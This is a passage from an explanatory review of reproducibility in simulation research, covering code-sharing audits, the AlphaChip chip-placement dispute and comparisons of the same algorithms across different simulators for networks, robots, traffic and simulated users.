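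Chouaki and colleagues observe that researchers rarely compared a new RL method with other RL methods and mostly used classic methods instead. They attribute this partly to the lack of open code. The examples of Lyon and Osaka fit that explanation, since a team that cannot run another team's method has to write its own version or leave it out. The review is small and limited to papers its authors considered recent and relevant, so "one in 14" is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. It also covers work only up to early 2023, and researchers have since released more open ride-hailing simulators.

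In their 2025 study of robotaxi research, Li and colleagues examine papers in more depth but do not count how many have each problem. Besides the missing fleet sizes and pruned road maps, they find that many researchers divide a city into regions and simulate only the movements between them, often without reporting how they drew the regions. The regions could be census districts, a uniform grid or clusters of past trips, and their number and layout affect how well an algorithm appears to perform. Researchers also often leave out how they cleaned and filtered the trip data.

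Another gap arises because authors sometimes state a realistic problem at the start of a paper, then simplify it in the experiments, without clearly telling the reader, to make it computable. Li and colleagues call this implicit relaxation. Suppose Lyon's paper defines dispatch with limited parking, but its simulator lets any number of idle cars wait at any corner. A rival algorithm that respects the parking limit would look worse because it solves a harder problem. Li and colleagues note that most robotaxi studies assume unlimited parking, whether or not their authors state it.

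Even task names vary between papers. Some authors use "dispatching" only for matching cars to riders, while others also use it for sending empty cars elsewhere. Li and colleagues recommend "matching" for the first task and "rebalancing" for the second.

They end with a checklist. The paper should specify:

- the model of the system, for instance whether it tracks individual cars or treats traffic as a flow
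- the task and its constraints, such as fleet size, charging and parking
- the objective
- the assumptions about demand, congestion, passengers and uncertainty
- the algorithm
- the experiment, including the source and preparation of the data, the simulator, the level of detail of the road network, all parameters with reasons for their values where applicable, and measures of success that match what the paper claims to improve

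The code should be public, well organised and documented, with step-by-step instructions for installing it and running an example. Li and colleagues suggest substitutes for authors who cannot release everything. If the trip data are confidential, authors can still publish the area and period covered, how demand was distributed and how often the data were sampled. Authors with confidential code can publish unambiguous pseudocode, which describes each step in structured plain language, along with the settings and any external software the program used. Others could then build a comparable experiment, although they could not reproduce the original numbers.

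The checklist includes most of the details that the wireless audits counted as missing, but not seeds, although Li and colleagues ask elsewhere in the study for the average and spread of results over several seeds. Scoring code is covered only by the general request for public code, so two papers could satisfy every item about the text and still count served riders differently.

In the MIT article *Before autonomous vehicles scale up researchers call for stronger scientific standards*, the study's senior author, Gioele Zardini, explains why this matters outside universities. A city could let in a large robotaxi fleet because simulations predicted less congestion, without knowing all the assumptions behind the prediction. In the earlier congestion example, one such assumption reversed which policy looked better.

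### How far the counts can be trusted

The audits used different tests, and the rates in this table are comparable only in a rough way.

| Audit | Papers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurkowski and colleagues | 114 on wireless networks, 2000–2005 | Authors state that code is available | 0 |
| Hiranandani and colleagues | 105 on wireless networks, 2006–2010 | Authors name the simulator | 45% |
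| Sinurat and colleagues | 193 on SSDs, 2010–2020 | Public artifact | 6.7% |
| Riehl and colleagues | More than 11,000 transport simulations | Supplementary material | Under 2% |
| Ji and colleagues | 10,480 on transport, 2019–2024 | Public code | 5% |
| Jalali and colleagues, as described by Huang and Cetinkaya | 100 on health policy and epidemiology | Code and a discussion of reproducibility | About 2% |
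| *A meta-epidemiological assessment* | 1,338 on infectious diseases | Both code and data | 14% |
| *On the application, reporting, and sharing of in silico simulations* | 423 on genetics | Source code | 19.4% |
| *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence* | 482 on statistical methods | Code | 47% |
| Chouaki and colleagues | 14 on RL for ride-hailing and robotaxis | Public repository | 1 paper |

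Despite these differences, every audit that checked for code found it for fewer than half of the papers, and in transport and storage the rate was below 10%. Careless counting alone could hardly explain this. If the true rate in transport were 50%, Ji and colleagues would have missed nine out of ten papers with code, and their check against human readers rules that out.

When a paper has no link to its code, the authors may still have sent the code to anyone who asked or posted it later, and an auditor who reads only the paper would not know. But some journals let authors satisfy a sharing rule by promising to provide material "on reasonable request", which may not mean much in practice. A public repository can also be nearly empty, as the mediocre ones in transport suggest.

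Trends in disclosure differ by field. Disclosure rose in transport between 2019 and 2024, stayed about the same for infectious disease models between 2019 and 2021, and got worse on some measures at MobiHoc between the early and late 2000s. No audit has applied the same questions to MobiHoc papers since 2010. The transport trend is the best evidence of progress because one method covered all six years, but disclosure there started from a very low level.

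Audits also can't show whether results from unreleased code are wrong. A private simulator can be accurate, and a public one can contain errors, like the package that Karim examined. For a paper without code, an auditor can only record that nobody outside the team has been able to check for errors.

A count of repositories also doesn't show whether the code in them works. Sinurat and colleagues tested 13 public artifacts, and 8 failed to compile. Such testing takes much more work per paper than reading does. For example, *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) reports attempts to reproduce the results of eight open healthcare models. Few researchers take on such work. Huang and Cetinkaya cite a search of six prominent journals that found 348 articles on agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. Only nine of those articles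 set out to replicate all or part of an existing model.

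## Attempts to reproduce published results

### Eight open healthcare models

Rerunning someone else's simulation can take days even when the code is public. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* covers eight models of services such as stroke treatment, intensive care and disease screening, all with public code in Python or R. The research team allowed itself up to 40 hours of work per model, excluding computing time, to repair the code, write missing parts and ask the original authors for help.

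The team tried to reproduce 63 tables, figures and in-text results from the eight papers and succeeded with 49. It reproduced four papers completely, two in under four hours and two in 12 to 15 hours. It spent 18 to 28 hours on each of the other four and reproduced them only in part. For one of these papers it reproduced 16 of 17 results, and for another only 1 of 8.

Most of the trouble came from ordinary omissions. In half the papers, the parameters in the code differed from those in the article. Six of the seven papers that compared several scenarios left out the code for them, and the written descriptions were often too vague to replace it. Three papers gave no random seeds, so the team couldn't tell whether a different number came from chance or an error. Only one paper included the code for all its reported results. Half the models had no licence, and the team had to ask the authors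 to add one.

The success rate depends on how much repair one allows. The Association for Computing Machinery's badge for reproduced results allows only minor fixes, and just one of the eight papers would have earned it.

The team also scored the papers on two reporting checklists, which overlap with the one that Li and colleagues propose for robotaxi studies. Papers that met more criteria were no easier to reproduce. Eight papers are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and some items clearly helped, such as a full list of input parameters. But authors can describe a model thoroughly and still publish code with the wrong parameters.

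One researcher did all the reruns, and deciding whether a result matched took some judgement. The sample is also favourable, since the team chose only papers with public code. In an earlier review of 564 healthcare papers of this kind, 8.3% had shared their code.

### Google's method for laying out a chip

The most closely examined case of a partly closed experiment comes from chip design. A chip can hold a few hundred large blocks called macros, typically memory, and hundreds of thousands or millions of tiny logic components called standard cells. Engineers have to place the macros before software places the cells and connects everything with wires. A bad arrangement makes the wires long, which delays signals and uses more power, and it can also crowd too many wires into one spot.

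In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an RL program could place the macros in under six hours, with layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all key measures. Google later named the program AlphaChip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a game. The program starts with an empty grid, places one block at a time and receives a reward only when it has finished. Before it is used on a new chip, it is trained on other designs, a step called pre-training.

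The real quality of a layout emerges only after design software has placed all the standard cells and routed the wires. RL needs a score for every attempt, so Google's program trains on a quicker estimate, the proxy cost. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, set out how it works. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the formula as

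R = W + γD + λC

where a lower R is better. W stands for wire length. For each group of points that have to be connected, the program takes the smallest rectangle that encloses them and adds its width to its height. W is the average of these sums, divided by the width plus the height of the chip. D is the average density of the fullest 10% of grid squares. C, for congestion, is the average of the worst 5% of the estimates of how crowded the wires will be in each square. The weights γ and λ set how much density and congestion count.

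### What outsiders could not see

The Nature paper promised its code "upon reasonable request". Google published a version of it, called Circuit Training, in January 2022, about seven months after the paper. Most of the chip designs stayed private. Google had trained the program on 20 blocks from its own AI chips, known as TPUs, and the paper's main test results were also for TPU blocks. One test design, a processor called Ariane, was public.

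Two functions were also closed, one that positions the standard cells around the macros and one that calculates the proxy cost. Together they are the simulator in which the program learns. According to Cheng and colleagues, the paper did not document either function clearly, and the published code only called them inside a compiled program that outsiders could not read. Google's authors later said that they had supplied the functions in this form to make them run faster, and that every line of the RL method itself was public.

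The paper and the code also differed. The paper sets both weights in the proxy cost to 0.01, but the code used 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, and Google engineers advised the San Diego group to use 0.5 for both. The code also used a starting position for every component from earlier design software, which the paper did not mention. Outsiders could train the program on Ariane and get a score, but they could not see how the score was calculated or check the results on TPUs.

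### Rebuilding the missing parts

The San Diego group began asking Google engineers questions in April 2022 and worked out what the two functions did. The first moves clusters of standard cells, which all start at the centre of the chip. Connections pull on the clusters with a force that grows with distance, and overlapping components push each other apart. After each step, the function scales the forces so that no cluster moves further than a set maximum, and it cancels any move that would take a cluster off the chip.

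The second function estimates congestion by routing every connection in a simplified way. It ignores connections within a single grid square, routes a connection between two squares as an L, and splits a connection among four or more squares into pairs that share a source. Then it adds the wiring space that the macros take up. Cheng and colleagues wrote open versions of both functions, compared their output with Google's on Ariane, and published everything in the MacroPlacement repository.

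They also prepared test cases that others could use from three open processor designs: Ariane, with 133 macros, BlackParrot, with 220, and MemPool Group, with 324. A chip layout has to fit a particular manufacturing process. The first study used an open 45-nanometre process and a private 12-nanometre process from the chip maker GlobalFoundries. Because the second process is private, even this project had to publish some results as ratios, much as DiDi rescaled the rates for its six cities.

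Each finished layout then went through commercial software from Cadence, which placed the cells, routed the wires and measured wire length, power and timing. Anyone with a licence can repeat this step, because Cadence let the group publish its scripts.

Google's program competed with human experts, Cadence's automatic placer, an academic program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that the Nature paper had also used as a baseline. Annealing, which doesn't learn from earlier chips, starts from some layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two blocks. It keeps the improvements and, to avoid getting stuck in the first decent layout, also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, but fewer as the search goes on.

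### The first results and the dispute

The group presented its results in March 2023. Communications of the ACM (2023) reported that human experts and annealing beat Google's program in most cases. Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the group, had reviewed the original paper for *Nature* and written in a commentary there that the results could seem magical to people in the field, so he was hardly an opponent from the start. But he was also the senior author of RePlAce, so the comparison included a rival method from the group itself.

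Igor Markov, a chip-design expert and former University of Michigan professor, then published a critique in which he cross-checked the Nature paper against the San Diego study and an unpublished manuscript from inside Google. The manuscript claimed that a well-built annealing program beat the RL method. Markov accused Google's team of selective reporting and irreproducible practices, and suggested that test data had probably leaked into training.

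The Google authors Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean answered both in *That Chip Has Sailed* (November 2024). They deny all of Markov's charges and say that he offered no evidence for them. They add that he had co-written the unpublished manuscript without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. An internal Google committee had found that the manuscript's data did not support its conclusions. *Nature* opened an investigation in 2023 and had the paper reviewed a second time. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor who concluded that there was "little that actually needs correcting". The journal published an addendum in September 2024, and Google released a pre-trained version of the program.

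Some of the numbers that critics quoted are not independent evidence, because they rest on the San Diego group's work. In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, Patrick Madden of Binghamton University scores placement tools by the wire they needed on 18 chips. With RePlAce at 1, annealing gets 1.17 and Google's program 1.35. Madden took Google's result from the San Diego group. Markov cites running times of 32.31 hours for Google's program, 12.5 for annealing and 0.05 for a Cadence tool, and these figures also rest on that group's work. If the group had run Google's program badly, its own comparison, Madden's and Markov's would all be wrong in the same way.

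### Google's objections and a second study

Goldie and colleagues argued that the group had indeed run it badly. The group responded by repeating and extending the work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review. (The Google authors had pointed out that nobody peer-reviewed the first study.)

Google's main objection was that the group had skipped pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo by a version that has never seen a game of Go. In the Nature paper, the chip-placement program without pre-training needed 48 hours on Ariane to come close to the pre-trained version's 6-hour result. The group had said in 2023 that it could not repeat the pre-training because Google had released neither the 20 TPU blocks nor the pre-training code. Google replied that its code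 had always supported pre-training, which only means running the program on several designs.

In the second study, Cheng and colleagues started from Google's pre-trained version and from one they pre-trained themselves. On three versions of Ariane, the program reached a good layout about as fast without pre-training as with it. On a design with 532 macros, both pre-trained versions converged, but the one without pre-training did not. Pre-training therefore seems to matter for large designs, as Google said, and the first study had not used it.

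Google also complained about computing power. The original experiment used 512 processes to collect experience and 16 graphics processors, while the 2023 study used 26 and 8. The group increased the number of collection processes to 256 but kept the 8 graphics processors. It cited a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommends an eight-processor setup and reports that adding collection processes mainly saves time. As a more direct check, the group ran tests on the version of Ariane that Google had published. Its runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761 with pre-training and 0.772 without, against 0.787 for Google's best published run. A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to explain the results, at least on that design.

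Goldie and colleagues showed training curves from four of the six original test cases and argued that the group had stopped too early in all of them. The group doubled the training from the 200 rounds suggested in Google's guide to 400, and gave the larger designs up to three attempts.

The old test chips were another weak point. Google's work is on processes of 7 nanometres and below, where wires get in each other's way at lower densities than on a 45-nanometre chip, so the weights in the proxy cost may need adjusting. The group added an open academic 7-nanometre process for its three designs. It also converted Google's 7-nanometre Ariane to a standard format and made copies two and four times as large. But Google's file lacks timing data, so the group could compare only wire length and proxy cost on those versions.

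Google suspected that the rebuilt functions contained errors. In the updated study, annealing uses them while it searches, but Google's own compiled program calculates the final proxy cost of every layout. An error in the rebuilt functions could therefore only have misdirected annealing's search.

The Google authors also objected that Cadence's placer came out years after their method and might have built on it. The group replied that the placer was already in Cadence's 2019 software, and ran versions 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1 on the 7-nanometre Ariane. The layouts from all three used 13% to 17% less wire than those from Google's pre-trained program.

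The group's new results supported Google on one point. The 2023 study had found that starting positions from commercial software shortened the final wires by up to 10%, which suggested that the RL program had undisclosed help. Goldie and colleagues called the test contrived, because the group had compared these positions with an arrangement that piled all the components into one spot. In their own test on a TPU block, wire length was 5,176 with the starting positions and 5,133 without. When the group repeated its experiment with the newer code, the starting positions no longer made a noticeable difference.

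Goldie and colleagues also reported that more than ten requests since February 2024 for the processed chip designs behind the 45-nanometre results had been unsuccessful. The group now says that all the data for the updated study are in its repository.

Cheng and colleagues list ten objections from the Google authors and mark them all as fully addressed, which is a little generous. They still had half as many graphics processors as the Nature experiment. They also left out DREAMPlace, an open program that Google now recommends for positioning the standard cells, saying they were testing the method in the paper and not later mixtures. They did try it at a reviewer's suggestion, but the reviewers later advised them to drop the results, which are now in the repository. The main comparison therefore does not cover the best version of Google's method.

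### What the updated study found

The comparison covered nine cases: three designs in each of three manufacturing processes. Annealing had the best proxy cost in six cases, Google's pre-trained program in two, and Google's program without pre-training in one. Google's three wins were all on MemPool Group, the largest design. After routing, annealing needed less wire than the pre-trained program in seven cases, and Cadence's placer needed the least of all in eight. On the two larger designs, the human experts' layouts beat the pre-trained program's on the final measures in five of six cases.

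The timing results are more favourable to Google. Total slack measures how late signals on a chip arrive, added up over all the signals that miss their deadlines, so a value closer to zero is better. The paper reports that the pre-trained program had better total slack than annealing in six of the nine cases, but its results table supports five at most.

The 45-nanometre BlackParrot gives an idea of the trade-offs:

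| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Total slack (nanoseconds) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 | – |

The CPU-hours count one graphics processor as ten CPUs, a conversion the group takes from Google's paper. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, running the pre-trained program would cost about $2,100 and running annealing about $36.

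Annealing has the best proxy cost here but the worst timing of the five, while the human experts have the worst proxy cost but the best timing. The proxy cost, which Google's program learns to reduce, is therefore a poor guide to what the engineers want. The group also checked 30 layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane to see whether those with a lower proxy cost did better on the final measures. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power, and 0.05 and 0.09 for two measures of timing.

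Goldie and colleagues had already criticised a similar test in the 2023 study because it included only layouts with a low proxy cost. They also argue that machine learning often works well with training goals that are only loosely related to the real one. Leaving out bad layouts does tend to weaken a correlation, so the proxy may still be useful for telling a terrible layout from a good one. It seems much less useful for choosing among good ones, which is what comparing strong methods requires. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), from Nanjing University and the Chinese technology company Huawei, reach a similar view from outside the dispute. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, they write that RL placers often fall short of expert layouts because their rewards mostly concern wire length, and they train a reward on experts' finished layouts instead.

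The ranking also depends on the weights. With both at 0.5, the pre-trained program's BlackParrot layout scores much better than the human one. With both at 0.01, as in the Nature paper, the human layout would score better by 0.078 to 0.084, assuming the paper scaled the three parts of the cost as the released code does.

The timing results are also noisy. In the main comparison on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the pre-trained program had a total slack of −105 nanoseconds and annealing had −141, which counts as a win for Google. But when the group ran annealing with ten different seeds, −141 was the worst result and the average was −94. Nine runs of Google's program without pre-training ranged from −60 to −355, and even runs with the same seed on the same kind of machine gave different results. Most cases in the main comparison have only one reported layout per method, so a count of timing wins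 is weak evidence for either method.

Cheng and colleagues also cannot regenerate the clustered designs from their own 2023 study, because the tool in Google's pipeline that sorts standard cells into clusters offered no way to set a random seed. They have since written an add-on that accepts a seed. Their annealing program now gives identical results on different processors, and several outside researchers have reproduced those results.

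The group also put more effort into its annealing program than into Google's program. Between the two studies, it improved the annealing program, which now runs 80 searches at once and stops nine times to replace the weaker ones with copies of the eight best. It ran Google's program almost entirely on default settings. Uneven tuning usually favours a method's inventors, but here it favoured the baseline. This probably does not explain the whole result, because the 2023 annealing program already had a better proxy cost than the pre-trained program in two of the three 45-nanometre cases.

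### Newer results on public designs

Google has published few results on public chip designs. The Nature paper included results on Ariane, and Goldie and colleagues cite a 2021 follow-up on designs from a 2015 public contest. After the 2024 release, Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results and received none. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which outsiders had reproduced the Nature paper's claims.

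Researchers from Google DeepMind have since contributed to a paper that does rely on public tests, *See it to Place it* (Uchendu, Goel and colleagues, 2026). Ebrahim Songhori and Joe Wenjie Jiang worked on both this paper and the Nature paper. The method shows pictures of earlier layouts to Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and asks it to suggest where the macros should go. An existing placement program then works out the details. With ChiPFormer, a placer that learned from earlier layouts, the suggestions shortened the wires on 9 of 10 public designs, by up to 32%. With DREAMPlace, they shortened the wires on all eight designs tested, by up to 4.4%. These are gains over ChiPFormer and DREAMPlace alone, so they don't answer the question about AlphaChip.

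Other groups have published scores for AlphaChip that look much worse than San Diego's. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), which compares placement methods on public designs, lists wire lengths for AlphaChip on six chips that are 2.6 to 7.5 times those of EfficientPlace, a later RL method. These scores come from the paper that introduced EfficientPlace, so they may favor the new method. In the San Diego tests, pre-trained AlphaChip never used more than about 1.5 times as much wire as the best rival. The two studies may measure wire length differently, which could explain part of the gap.

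### How much one case can prove

The updated study uses publicly available chip designs to test what Google released. The Nature paper's central claim is about how well its program handles TPU blocks after training on 20 other TPU blocks. Both could be right, since a program might do very well on designs that resemble its training set and only moderately on processors that don't. Cheng and colleagues can't test this because the TPU designs are private.

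Goldie and colleagues cite AlphaChip's use in production chips as evidence for the method. By their count, Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPUs, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, plus 7 in its Axion processors, and the program's lead over human experts grew each time. MediaTek, a large chip company, has said that it extended the method for its own designs. Goldie and colleagues also argue that Google would not accept inferior layouts in a multi-billion-dollar project to protect a research paper. This is a fair point, because the engineers who chose the layouts had to answer for the chips.

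Goldie and colleagues describe a blind test from 2020 in which Google's engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing where each came from. The program beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The engineers' preference does not show that RL was necessary to produce the layouts. As Goldie and colleagues describe it, the test compared the program with human experts and the two commercial placers, but not with simulated annealing, the baseline that did best on proxy cost in San Diego. Google could not publish comparisons with the commercial tools because the vendors' licences forbid it.

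The case also can't show how often results from private simulators fail to hold up. Researchers spent more than three years on this paper because its claims were spectacular and contested, and one paper picked for being controversial can't give a rate. It is better evidence of how much work checking takes. The San Diego group needed answers from Google's engineers, permission from Cadence, layouts from experts at other institutions and a great deal of computing time. A typical paper on dispatching taxis will never get that much attention.

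The dispute narrowed with each release of code or models. Google's pre-trained model let the group answer the main objection to its first study, and with the newer code it got a different result on the starting positions. The largest remaining disagreement is over how well the program works on TPU designs, which Google has kept private. Madden doesn't think companies have to publish such designs. He told Communications of the ACM that everybody in the industry has secrets, and that this is why the field has public benchmarks, on which anyone can run a private method and show the resulting layout.

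## The same algorithms in different simulators

The San Diego group spent years on the missing parts of one simulator. A more direct way to find out how much the choice of simulator matters is to run the same algorithms in two simulators and compare the scores and rankings. Several groups have done this, and the rankings changed more often than one would hope.

### Wireless networks

Some of the earliest tests of this kind come from research on wireless devices that relay messages to one another without masts. *On the Accuracy of MANET Simulators* (Cavin, Sasson and Schiper, 2002) compared NS-2, OPNET and GloMoSim using flooding, one of the simplest protocols. In flooding, a device that receives a message for the first time waits a random time, then sends it to every device in range, and it ignores later copies. All three simulators ran the same scenario, with 50 devices in a square kilometre,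 ten of which sent 100 messages each.

The simulators gave very different results. The highest success rate, meaning the share of messages that got through, was roughly half as high in NS-2 as in the other two. OPNET produced about three times as many duplicate messages and much longer delays. Even the general trend of the success rate as the transmission range increased differed between simulators.

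Cavin and colleagues could not tell which simulator was closest to reality. They also had to build the protocol separately for each one, so some of the gap may come from differences between their three versions. Since they ran only one protocol, their test can't show whether several protocols would rank differently from one simulator to another.

Takai, Martin and Bagrodia (2001), in *Effects of Wireless Physical Layer Modeling in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, had already identified the causes of such a gap. They ran NS-2 and GloMoSim on 36 identical scenarios, kept the devices still and gave both programs the same precomputed routes. GloMoSim delivered fewer messages throughout. In the worst case, 65.4% of messages arrived in NS-2 and 40.1% in GloMoSim. The gap was small when nearly all or nearly none of the messages arrived and large in between, where researchers also find the biggest differences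 between protocols.

Two settings in the radio model explained almost all of the difference in results. To decide whether a message gets through, GloMoSim added up all the interfering signals, while NS-2 compared the message with a single earlier one. NS-2 also sent the opening part of each transmission in half the time that the Wi-Fi standard requires. When Takai and colleagues changed GloMoSim to match NS-2 on both settings, the two simulators gave nearly the same results. They changed GloMoSim only because they knew it better, although this meant copying NS-2's timing error.

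They also compared two routing protocols, AODV and DSR, inside GloMoSim with different models of how radio signals fade and when a device can read them. Under the mildest conditions in one set of tests, AODV delivered 75% of messages and DSR 43%. Under the harshest, DSR did better, delivering 33% to AODV's 24%. When a connection fails, AODV starts a new search across the network, while DSR first tries other stored routes. Those routes are often useless if the connection failed because a neighbouring device moved away, but they may still work if it failed because of noise.

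### The one-legged robot

Hopper is a simulated robot with a torso and one leg that has to hop forward without falling over. RL researchers use two versions of it, one in a collection called OpenAI Gym and one in DeepMind's Control Suite. Both use the same program, MuJoCo, to compute the physics.

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained three RL methods, SAC, MBPO and ALM, on both versions, with 30 seeds each and the same settings throughout. SAC learns directly from trial and error, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts what the robot's actions will do. In Gym, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. The ranking changed in the Control Suite, where SAC did poorly but MBPO and ALM earned no reward, even after moderate tuning.

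The two versions share a name but have different rules. In Gym, the robot earns points for staying upright and for moving forward, and the attempt ends when it falls over. In the Control Suite, every attempt lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot earns nothing while it is down. The Control Suite robot also has an extra joint.

Voelcker and colleagues suspected the early ending, so they removed it from the Gym version. SAC and ALM scored about the same as before, and only MBPO got worse, so the ending alone can't explain the gap. They did not test the reward or the extra joint separately.

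A fourth method, DIAYN, tries to learn many skills that are easy to tell apart, without any reward for hopping. In the original Gym tests, the robot learned a variety of lively movements. When Voelcker and colleagues ran their own version of DIAYN in the Control Suite, each skill moved the robot straight into a fixed pose and held it there. Different poses met DIAYN's goal because they were easy to tell apart, and the Control Suite did not end an attempt when the robot lay on the floor.

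The experiment offers limited evidence about simulators, because it kept the physics engine and changed the robot and the rules. The two versions could be seen as different tasks, though Voelcker and colleagues argue that a method that is good at making a leg hop ought to manage both, and that researchers rarely justify their choice between them. The experiment also covers only one type of robot. Another method that learns a model, TD-MPC2, does well on the Control Suite version, so the failure does not extend to all such methods.

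### Traffic signals

Traffic signal control is closer to dispatching taxis, and its researchers mainly use two open simulators, SUMO and CityFlow. SUMO models drivers in more detail, while CityFlow is faster and was built for RL. *LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) lists 21 published signal-control methods, 11 tested in SUMO and 10 in CityFlow, with none listed under both.

LibSignal converts road maps and traffic between the formats of two simulators, SUMO and CityFlow, and runs the same controllers in each. SUMO lets drivers change their route and moves stuck cars further along, so Mei and colleagues switched both features off to match the simulators more closely. On a network in Hangzhou, the average trip under a controller called MaxPressure had taken 255 seconds in SUMO and 365 in CityFlow. After these changes, it took 350 seconds in SUMO. Some differences remained, such as SUMO's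 drivers slowing randomly as they approach a light.

The main comparison covers four road networks and includes both RL controllers and hand-written ones, such as fixed timers and MaxPressure, which favours the direction with the largest difference between the queues before and after the crossing. The table ranks the controllers by average travel time and counts the pairs that were in the same order in both simulators.

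| Road network | Controllers | Pairs in the same order | Fastest in CityFlow | Fastest in SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single crossing | 9 | 34 of 36 | FRAP | FRAP |
| 4×4 grid | 10 | 40 of 45 | IDQN | IDQN |
| Cologne, one crossing | 9 | 24 of 36 | MAPG | IDQN |
| Cologne, three crossings | 9 | 23 of 36 | MPLight | MaxPressure |

Travel times often differed greatly between simulators. At the single crossing, the travel time under MaxPressure was 304 seconds in CityFlow and 138 in SUMO, but the ranking of the controllers hardly changed.

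The order was much less stable on the more complex Cologne networks. At the single crossing, the RL method MAPG was the best controller in CityFlow, with 46.7 seconds, but needed 1,106 seconds in SUMO, where only 152 cars got through instead of 2,000. IPPO, another RL method, also did far worse in SUMO. The other seven controllers finished in the same order in both simulators. Mei and colleagues note that MAPG and IPPO learn slowly and that all training stopped after 200 rounds, so the two might have improved with more training. The published results give one figure per controller with no measure of spread, so readers can't tell how much of the reordering is due to chance.

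LightSim differs from SUMO more than CityFlow does, because it models traffic as a fluid flowing between short sections of road instead of moving individual cars. *LightSim* (Su and Deng, 2026) reports that RL methods train three to seven times faster in this simulator than in SUMO and that their rankings stay the same.

Su and Deng's main test of RL rankings used one crossing, with five variants of RL methods and five seeds in each simulator, for 50 training runs in total. Three variants received a reward for keeping queues short, and PPO beat A2C, which beat DQN, in both simulators. The other two, PPO and DQN with a reward based on the queue difference that MaxPressure uses, ranked in the opposite order in the second simulator. Three of the four comparisons between methods with the same reward therefore agreed. The rewards were on different scales, since LightSim added up queues over the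 whole run and the SUMO version used a normalised figure for each step. Su and Deng warn readers to compare only the order.

Three out of four is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at least three of these four comparisons would agree about a third of the time even if the two simulators' rankings were unrelated. The agreement may also be unstable. In another experiment in the paper, Su and Deng trained DQN and PPO at a single crossing in LightSim with a queue reward, the same amount of training and five seeds, and DQN finished ahead of PPO, with −5.23 per step against −6.89.

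The agreement broke down on a 4×4 grid of crossings, where PPO beat DQN in LightSim and DQN beat PPO in SUMO. Su and Deng blame differences in what the methods observed, what they could do and how they earned rewards. That explanation doesn't cover the hand-written controllers, which don't learn from rewards. The number of cars that left the grid in an hour puts the three controllers that ran in both simulators in exactly opposite orders:

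| Controller | Cars in LightSim | Cars in SUMO |
|---|---|---|
| SOTL (keeps a light green while cars approach) | 18,879 | 16,010 |
| Fixed timer | 18,523 | 16,063 |
| MaxPressure | 17,668 | 16,462 |

The paper's text nonetheless states that adaptive controllers beat the fixed timer in both simulators. At a single crossing, the controllers' totals were almost identical in both simulators, but there was so little traffic that almost any controller would have let everyone through.

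A small change to LightSim's own assumptions also had a large effect. By default, cars set off at full flow the moment a light turns green. When Su and Deng added a two-second start-up period, the average delay under a version of MaxPressure that could switch every five seconds rose from 1.1 to 40.7 seconds. Each switch now took seven seconds of yellow, red and start-up time for as little as five seconds of green.

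### Language models as simulated people

Some simulators imitate people instead of roads. EIBench tests how well language models deal with someone who is upset, angry or pushy, played by a second language model. After every reply, the second model updates one number for how upset the person is and another for how good the relationship is. The final score places the end of the conversation on a scale where +100 is a good outcome and −100 a bad one, both defined beforehand, and 0 is no change.

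Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, scored 15 models on 213 scenarios, once with Qwen3-Max simulating the user and once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of these two models ranked higher when it simulated the user itself than when the other did. Qwen3-Max came third instead of eleventh, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second instead of tenth.

The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93 without those two models and, calculated from the published ranks, about 0.70 with them. Some of the agreement comes from easy cases, since two small Qwen models finished last under both simulators. Models in the middle still changed rank. MiniMax-M2.5, for instance, was thirteenth with one simulated user and eighth with the other.

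Zhu and colleagues also collected more than 4,000 judgements from people who talked to pairs of anonymous models and chose the better one. The human ranking correlated at 0.82 with the Qwen3-Max ranking and 0.70 with the DeepSeek one. People ranked Gemini-3-Flash second, but the simulated users ranked it eighth and tenth. After reading some of the conversations, the researchers suspected that people gave more weight to phrases such as "let's figure this out together" than the simulated users did. Two simulators can therefore agree because they both miss the same thing.

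Training with a simulator gave a model an advantage similar to the one a model has when it is also the simulator. Zhu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations with Qwen3-Max as the user. The trained model scored +28.7 with that simulated user, higher than any of the 15 models, but +18.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user, which would have put it eighth. Training helped with both users, since the untrained model had scored +3.4 and +5.8, but testing only with Qwen3-Max would have made the trained model look like the best of all.

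### Variation inside one simulator

Results can also change when the simulator stays the same. During training, an RL method has to try some actions it does not currently rate highest to find better ones. This is harder in dispatch because two cars can't take the same rider. Methods therefore usually rate every pairing of car and rider, add random noise to the ratings, and pick the best overall matching.

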